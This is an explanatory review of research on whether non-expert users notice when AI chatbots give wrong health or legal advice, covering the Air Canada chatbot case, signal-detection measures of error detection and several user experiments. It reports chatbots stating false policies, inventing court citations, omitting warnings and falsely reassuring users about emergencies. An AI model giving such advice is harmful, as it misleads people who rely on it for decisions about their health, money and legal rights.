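# Whether non-expert users can notice when an AI advisor is wrong

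## What counts as noticing an error, and how is it measured?

An AI advisor is a system, usually a chatbot, that a person asks for guidance on a decision of their own. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. People ask them about symptoms, leases, tax and pensions. Many of these people are non-expert, or lay, users, meaning they have no professional training in the field the advice concerns, so a cardiologist asking about a will is a lay user. AI advisors make mistakes, and often only the person reading the answer is in a position to catch them. Experiments can measure how often lay users do, but the result depends a good deal on what the experimenter counts as catching a mistake.

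Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is a well-documented example of a user missing a chatbot's error. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not grant the fare after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the refund, and learned the real rule from Air Canada's employees. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records that the chatbot's reply linked to the page that contradicted it. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on the day of the chat to ask how big the discount would be, but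 there is no evidence that the refund rule came up. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was using.

### Kinds of error

Moffatt received a false statement, which is the easiest kind of error to picture and, in principle, to check, because a page somewhere contradicts it. Other kinds of error are harder to check because they leave less evidence to find.

An omission is an error in which advice leaves out something the person needed. Every sentence in the answer may be true, so a lay user who looked up each one would find nothing wrong. In medicine, at least, omissions account for much of the potential harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on clinical consultations, separates errors of commission (recommending an inappropriate action) from errors of omission (leaving out an appropriate one). Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6%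 of cases, and most of those errors were omissions. In *IatroBench* (2026), which rates the two harms separately, all six models averaged worse on omission than on commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission harm and 0.09 for commission harm. Opus, one of the six models, gave the ratings, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

Advice can also be true in general but wrong for the person who asked. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He had read in a ChatGPT conversation that bromide can replace chloride, which was probably advice for another purpose, such as cleaning. For three months he used sodium bromide instead of table salt. He arrived at a hospital believing that his neighbor was poisoning him, and his bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.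 His physicians never saw the conversation, which they thought was with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the reply listed bromide and included a remark that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. To notice the error, the man would have had to realize that the answer applied to uses other than diet.

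An AI advisor can also cite sources that do not exist. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the best-known example, which involves professionals: lawyers unknowingly filed a brief citing six court cases that an LLM had made up. Anyone who looks up such a citation will find nothing there, but the presence of a citation tends to make looking it up seem unnecessary.

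Real answers mix all of these. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an LLM's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to say whether a user who accepted it made a mistake. Earlier research mostly used tasks with clear right answers, so its methods work best for false statements and are much less informative about how people cope with omissions or with advice meant for somebody else.

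### From skepticism to reliance

To avoid the error, Moffatt would have had to doubt the reply, follow the link, and act on what the page said. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) name these steps in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Their review concerns "hallucinations", plausible output that is unfaithful to the facts or policy it should reflect, in systems that people take to be speaking for an organization. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source. A person can attempt this check and still miss the error, so verification has two layers. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision.

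Any of these can fail while the others work. Moffatt was not skeptical. Verification would have taken one click, and nothing suggests that Moffatt would have ignored the airline's own page after reading it. The tribunal thought it reasonable not to be suspicious, because a customer cannot know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

Users can also doubt an answer but fail to follow up. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarized articles and planned trips with an LLM whose answers contained planted misinformation. Accepting the misinformation despite hesitating over it was one of the habits that marked the heaviest overreliance (following advice that is wrong). Invented citations in court filings are a more serious version of the same failure, and judges have treated them as failures of professional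 verification. One public database listed 1,434 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

Checking an AI's sources can also make a user's decision worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 dermatology physicians an LLM's answers and its cited sources, and asked them to judge whether each source supported the answer. In 23 decisions, a physician started with the right answer but judged that a source supported the LLM's wrong answer. The physician gave up the right answer in 15 of these decisions.

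The last link, between finding an error and rejecting the advice, is harder to illustrate from experiments. For example, a tenant might read in a chatbot's answer that she may withhold rent, find a government page that contradicts it, and withhold the rent anyway because the chatbot's version seemed closer to her situation. Such reliance is not always a mistake. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Guo and colleagues (2024) make the related point that a participant in an experiment may judge the AI's accuracy correctly and still follow it against the researcher's expectations, because the participant disagrees with the researcher about how bad each outcome would be.

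A final decision is weak evidence of what went on before it. Somebody may avoid a wrong answer without suspecting anything, for instance by losing interest halfway through. Yet researchers have mostly recorded final decisions. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance while few measure the steps before it. In their table of 18 studies, all 18 are marked for reliance, six for verification, and two for skepticism. The last two counts overstate direct measurement, because researchers more often aimed an intervention at skepticism or verification than measured either one. Typically, they add a warning or a source to the answer, observe whether people follow the answer less, and infer from that whether skepticism changed.

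People can become skeptical because an answer looks implausible or contradicts something they know. They can also become skeptical because of the type of content. For example, a user who knows that chatbots often get dosages, policy terms or citations wrong might look harder at those. The review found no experiment that varied the type of content, so nobody has shown that this second kind of skepticism occurs. Field studies of advisors that organizations have deployed are rare, and there is no evidence on whether people scrutinize such advisors less than ordinary search results. For future work, Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring each step separately and observing behavior as it happens: which sources people open, whether they revise an answer, and how often they go back to the model.

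### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Detecting an error means treating wrong advice differently from right advice because something about the wrong advice seems incorrect. Counting how much wrong advice a person rejects isn't enough to show detection, because someone who rejects all advice also rejects all the wrong advice.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, handles this by keeping two counts. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects. The gap between them gives sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well the user separates wrong answers from right ones:

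d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A user who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they reject 5% of all answers or 95%. A user who rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.

What d′ leaves out is response bias, the user's general tendency to accept or reject. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), an experiment on spotting hazards in images, uses a common formula for it:

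β = exp(−0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] × d′)

When sensitivity is above zero, a β above 1 indicates reluctance to call an answer wrong, and a β below 1 indicates readiness to do so. The z of 0% or 100% is infinite, so when a participant catches every error or none, researchers move the rate slightly toward 50% before calculating. This adjustment can matter when an experiment shows each person only a few wrong answers.

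Suppose an AI advisor gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user rejects 30% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Then z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, so d′ is about 0.32. β is about 1.24, which means this user leans toward accepting answers.

The user has rejected 30 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only one in seven rejections was justified. Of the 790 answers the user accepted, 70 are wrong. The user's checking has therefore lowered the error rate only from 10% to 8.9%.

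Becoming more suspicious helps only a little. The table compares this user with one who has the same sensitivity but rejects far more answers, and with one who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| User | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in the example | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 30 | 180 | 8.9% |
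| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 60% | 47.5% | 0.32 | 60 | 427 | 7.8% |
| Higher sensitivity | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 60 | 180 | 5.3% |

The suspicious user catches twice as many errors but also rejects nearly half of the correct advice. If an experiment reported only the hit rate, this user would score the same as the user in the last row.

When the advisor is more accurate, a smaller share of the user's rejections are justified. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the user in the first row behaves as before, 3 of 201 rejections are justified. The user's ability to spot errors has not changed, but a user who learns from experience that nearly all their rejections are mistaken has good reason to stop rejecting answers.

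Few experiments on AI advice report these measures. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) do so in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, in which people completed a difficult quiz with help from a polite or neutral chatbot that occasionally gave wrong answers. Participants with the polite chatbot showed modestly higher sensitivity and a different response bias, and a count of accepted errors would not have separated these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same approach to people whose job is to oversee an AI system's output. In research on misinformation, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) note in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* that people more readily accept information that agrees with their views, which probably matters for advice as well. For example, a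 lay user who hopes a mole is harmless may judge that answer by a different standard than the opposite answer.

A measure that doesn't separate bias from sensitivity can make greater agreement with the AI look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which they followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, a combined score like this rises if people simply agree more.

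### Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance

Many experiments take another route and ask participants to answer alone, then show them the AI's advice, then let them answer again. Schemmer and colleagues devised a pair of ratios for this design:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

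Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both ratios would be 100% for an ideal user. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start. Schemmer and colleagues reason that if a person gives the same answer before and after seeing matching advice, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced them.

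Their own experiment shows why the two measures should be read together. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier (an older kind of AI, not an LLM). The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so when participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 70.4% of the time. They kept their first answer almost equally often whether the advice was bad or good. Treating 71.9% as a hit rate and 70.4% as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of roughly 0.04. The calculation is crude, since the two rates come from different sets of cases, but it suggests stubbornness more than detection.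 When the researchers highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% while relative self-reliance barely changed. The same rough calculation then gives a d′ of about 0.23, a real improvement from a very low start.

For lay users the ratios have a more basic problem. Relative self-reliance counts only people who already had the right answer, and people generally consult an advisor because they don't. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out all the combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Four of them involve wrong advice:

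| First answer | Final answer, after wrong advice | Usual label | Counted in relative self-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Yes, as a failure |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Yes, as a success |

The top row shows the common case of a lay user who did not know the answer, received a wrong one and accepted it. The row below shows the most desirable outcome, in which a user who did not know the answer doubted the advice and worked out the right one. The ratio excludes both cases. It would also exclude Moffatt, who apparently had no prior view on refund deadlines.

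Relative self-reliance uses only decisions in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and even experts produce few of these. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly without help, but only 48 of their 736 decisions combined a right first answer with wrong advice. Their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. Lay participants answering hard medical or legal questions would usually produce even fewer usable decisions, and those would come from the best-informed people in the sample.

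The ratios are nonetheless widely used. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 10 of them used these ratios. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers, and nearly half gave them tasks unrelated to anything they knew about. Twenty also asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. The ratios require that step, but it poorly suits people who consult a chatbot because they don't have an answer.

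### What ratings and guesses about authorship leave out

Many studies simply ask people how much they trust an advisor, but this measures their attitude rather than whether they rely on its advice. In the hotel experiment, the average trust rating was practically the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), but the share of right advice that participants adopted rose by nine percentage points with explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's stated readiness to rely on an AI with what they then did. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even if the correlation were perfect, a trust score alone would not show whether someone trusted a good advisor or a bad one, and following advice is a mistake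 only when the advice is wrong.

Satisfaction ratings can be misleading because users may rate an advisor higher when they notice fewer of its errors. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw web search results beside an LLM's answers were better at detecting hallucinations, and they rated the LLM lower because they had noticed its errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with an LLM more than conventional searching, even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that tracked only satisfaction might therefore remove the search results, which would raise its ratings while its users caught fewer errors.

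Telling AI-written text from human-written text is also a separate skill from noticing errors. Lay readers can do it to some degree, including with legal advice. But lawyers and LLMs can each be right or wrong, so a reader might identify every AI-written answer and still believe all the false ones. Researchers can calculate a d′ for guesses about authorship exactly as they do for errors, but it measures only how well people distinguish AI text from human text.

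## Can people tell when health advice is wrong?

In experiments so far, lay people have treated wrong health advice only slightly differently from correct advice. Many experiments asked people to rate a finished answer to someone else's question. Others had people consult a chatbot about an invented illness, which is closer to ordinary use but makes it harder to tell where a mistake came from.

### Judging a single answer

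Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared how lay people judge answers from doctors and from GPT-3, an LLM released in 2020. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". By this standard, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

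The researchers selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. They recruited 300 participants, split them among three experiments, and showed each person ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

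The second experiment comes closer to measuring whether people can tell when an answer is wrong. Its 96 participants did not know who had written the answers. They imagined that they were the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and rated it in other ways on five-point scales.

| Participants' judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
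| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a β of about 2, so participants had some sense of which AI answers were worse but were very reluctant to call any of them wrong. But they rejected the doctors' answers even more often, at 19%, so d′ falls to about −0.25 if the doctors' answers are used as the standard for right advice. Participants' willingness to follow the advice and their wish to look for more information did not differ significantly among the three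 types of answer.

In one question shown to participants, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that a collapsed lung is the usual cause, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the cause has little reason to doubt GPT-3's answer, which is also shorter and easier to follow.

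In the third experiment, 100 people rated answers randomly labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label mostly made little difference, but participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. The label had no measurable effect on trust in low-accuracy AI answers. Shekar and colleagues take this to mean that a trusted source raises trust only when the answer is also good. If they are right, participants did notice something about the weaker answers. But finding a significant effect for one set of answers and not the other is weak evidence that the label affected the two sets differently.

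The low-accuracy label is also weaker evidence of error than it sounds. An answer could receive it with one "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians, so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers that participants did not reject may therefore have been acceptable advice.

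The design also can't show what people would do about their own health. Participants judged one short reply to a stranger's question, couldn't ask follow-up questions, and never had to act on the reply. Most were between 18 and 49. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because those models still make mistakes, but people might find the newer errors easier or harder to notice.

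### Consulting a chatbot about symptoms

People who consult a chatbot themselves have to describe the problem and decide what to do about the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this whole process with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario should bring to mind. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action, and named every condition they thought relevant.

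The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses between August and October 2024.

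When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did so in 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases. The models alone chose it in only 56.3%, so even a participant who described everything and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong course.

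A participant can give a wrong final answer without having missed an error by the AI. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the right answers had been lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
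| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some errors happened because participants left out facts. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

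Chatbots diagnose poorly from incomplete descriptions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* describes a 2025 test of 21 models on cases from a medical manual. The models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early and were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well later, when they had more complete information. A user cannot catch this error by reading the reply carefully, because the reply may be a sensible response to what the user typed. The user would have to know which missing fact mattered, and patients often don't, which is why doctors ask them questions.

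The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added incorrect ones after the participant supplied more detail. In another, the model based its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One reply recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Most people in the UK would probably notice that error because they know their own emergency number. A wrong diagnosis is harder to notice because it usually looks like a correct one. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct.

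Participants then had to choose among these suggestions, and their choices are the experiment's closest measure of whether they could tell which ones were wrong. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were correct (95% CI 36.3% to 41.4%), compared with about 34.0% (95% CI 32.3% to 35.9%) if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The intervals do not overlap, which suggests that participants' judgment produced a real but small improvement of less than five percentage points. The comparison is slightly imprecise because participants could also list conditions they had thought of themselves.

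Participants dropped many correct suggestions along with the wrong ones. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers, so at least about half of the participants who had seen one left it out. Some may have kept their answers short, as participants listed 1.33 conditions on average and were paid £2.25. But the control group answered the same question for the same payment and did better, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the result.

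Choosing among possible illnesses is also harder than spotting a false statement. If a chatbot lists migraine, meningitis and tension headache as possibilities, it has not said anything false. The user still has to work out which one fits, and that is close to making the diagnosis.

Some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake. In the scenario about renal colic (kidney stone pain), Llama 3 at first misinterpreted one participant's symptoms, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. Another participant seems to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test whether the model's suggestions fitted. This check requires no outside source or medical training. Bean and colleagues report these as individual cases and give no rate.

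Participants were also more confident in their choice of action when it was correct, which suggests they had some sense of when they might be wrong. Still, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions.

### How often the advice is bad

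The harm from failing to notice bad advice depends on how common bad advice is. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions. They rated half of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat and 20% highly), according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

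Tiller and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and wrote questions designed to push the chatbots toward bad advice, so their 50% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. One question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, which assumes the benefits exist. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. They also tested old models. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

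The chatbots gave 40 of their roughly 50 highly problematic answers to open-ended questions. They did much better on closed questions, which often had a single correct answer. This difference matters because lay users may not know enough to ask a narrow question. The audit involved no lay users, so it does not measure whether they would notice the errors, but they would have had few warnings. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions and rarely added caveats, and none gave a fully accurate list of references.

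Draelos and colleagues also tested Claude, Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o, using the kind of questions patients ask when they want advice. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, they report that 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's were problematic. Between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe. These rates are lower than Tiller's, as expected with less hostile questions, but someone who asked one of these chatbots a few dozen questions would still probably have received some unsafe advice.

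### Omissions and false reassurance

*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, gives examples of false statements and omissions. Chatbots recommended that infants drink water, and a parent who searched for that advice would soon find a page contradicting it. Chatbots also left emergency precautions out of answers about miscarriage, which readers would notice only if they already knew about the precautions.

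Lay readers' ratings of completeness are a poor guide to what is missing. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers at least as complete and satisfactory as the doctors' answers. A small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had similar results. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences among the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay raters scored all three favorably and similarly. The two groups did not answer identical questions, so the comparison does not directly test which group detects more problems. But the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete and accurate tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so readers who prefer the clearest answer may be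 choosing a less complete one.

Lay people and experts can also disagree about whether an answer is right. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 prompts that imitated people trying to diagnose themselves from incomplete information. Expert and non-expert judges agreed on only 34% of the 94 answers. Professional training doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, since physicians in an experiment by Chanda and colleagues also gave up right answers for an AI's wrong ones.

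False reassurance is advice that treats a dangerous symptom as harmless. Bean and colleagues describe an example from two conversations with GPT-4o about a subarachnoid hemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told the first to seek emergency care but told the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Lying down in the dark is familiar advice for a migraine, so the second participant had no obvious reason to object to it.

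Reassurance also fits what many people already believe about their symptoms. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, participants in every group, including those who had no chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Someone who suspects a pain is nothing serious will not find a chatbot's reassurance odd, and will have less reason to look further.

Users rarely discover the mistake afterwards, either. Someone who goes to an emergency department unnecessarily usually finds out the same day, but someone who wrongly stays at home may find out much later or not at all. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that a falsely reassured user may never connect a delayed diagnosis with the conversation that led to it. The user's doctor can't make the connection either unless the user mentions the chatbot, because only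 the user and the company can see the conversation. Most headaches and most heartburn pass, so people who follow reassuring advice will usually recover, which makes the advisor look reliable even if it reassures everyone.

These errors affect a decision that people bring to chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage (deciding how urgently somebody needs care), cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Another survey, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, estimates that about 14 million Americans skipped seeing a provider because of information or advice from AI. Some of them presumably didn't need to go, but the survey can't distinguish them from those who did.

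In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature meant partly to advise people on how urgently to see a clinician. Researchers soon tested it on written cases and found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home, according to *CARE-Bench*. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that no clinician is there to catch such errors before they reach the patient. Too much urgency mostly leads to unnecessary visits, but too little can delay lifesaving treatment.

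Some answers are hard to classify as reassuring or not. *CARE-Bench* reproduces a reply to a vague question about dizziness. The reply included self-care advice, a list of circumstances in which to seek urgent help, and a request for more information. A user following it could have either stayed at home or gone to hospital.

### User studies from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with a newer model. The 2026 studies that asked lay people to judge wrong health information mostly used errors the researchers had planted, and people did slightly better at detecting them.

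Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four short texts. Two correctly stated that warm foot baths can help to reduce a fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants saw the texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. They generally rated the true texts as more credible, so they could tell the difference, but the ChatGPT and forum formats both made the false texts more believable. Because the forum format had this effect too, the conversational form may matter as much as the AI. The experiment used only two false texts, one of them about urine therapy, so it provides little evidence about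 whether people notice subtler errors.

The errors were less obvious in two experiments by Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), reported in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize discharge instructions that hospitals had given patients. In half of the conditions, the summary contained deliberate changes to critical medical details in three places. Participants saw the summary and the original side by side, so they could have found every error by comparing the two.

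Both groups, 338 students and 563 online workers, trusted the correct summaries more than the incorrect ones. Among the online workers, the estimated difference was only about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and it was smaller for people who habitually relied on AI. Ahmed and colleagues measured trust, not decisions, so some participants may have spotted an error and still given the AI a middling score. Even so, such a small difference suggests many people either did not compare the texts or did not notice what had changed.

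How often people notice wrong health advice also varies by question. In *But it sounded confident*, a July 2026 user study that varied both the accuracy and the tone of the advice, participants largely agreed with the accurate advice. They were strongly skeptical of the inaccurate advice in some scenarios, but in others a notable number agreed with it. An average detection rate for "health advice" would hide this variation, and a study's rate can be high or low depending on which errors it includes.

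Newer systems have been easier to test for safety than for whether users notice their mistakes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered three versions of a chatbot to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for medical safety and appropriateness. People who used the two versions designed for preparing for a doctor's visit felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often than people who used the third. The study did not test whether users noticed errors.

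Newer models still make errors that a user would need to catch. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three models on questions about breathing and lung problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Because the cases were different, the gap between these figures and the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health does not measure progress.

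Improving the questions that chatbots ask may be the change most likely to help lay users. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version Bean and colleagues tested, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A chatbot that asked whether a headache had come on suddenly could have prevented the dangerous advice about the dark room. The user would be safer but no better at noticing errors, and would still have to choose among the chatbot's suggestions.

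Only a test with real people can show how much this helps. Bean and colleagues also ran their experiment with an LLM playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. For each of the three models, the simulated patients' scores on naming conditions had no relationship to the human participants' scores.

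## Can people tell when legal advice is wrong?

We found no experiments that tested whether lay people catch errors planted in legal advice. The evidence in law is less direct than in medicine. Most of it comes from experiments on whether people prefer an AI's advice to a lawyer's, and from court records of errors that someone failed to catch.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people notice wrong legal advice. It tested three chatbots on Indian contract law and separately surveyed 380 Indian law students, but it didn't show the students any wrong answers, and law students are not quite lay users. Students who had come across invented citations several times reported checking citations more often than students who never had (4.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale). Finding invented citations may have made them careful,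 or students who check more may find more of them.

### Preferring AI advice and recognizing it

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 288 UK adults in total. They chose 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modeled on posts in a Reddit legal advice forum. For each question, they got one short answer from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer who specialized in the area. Every participant saw all 18 questions, half with GPT-4o's answer and half with the lawyer's.

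In the first experiment, 100 participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. The researchers told half of them who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

| Experiment | Participants | Willingness to act on GPT-4o's advice | Willingness to act on lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, author not named | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
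| 1, author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, author not named | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

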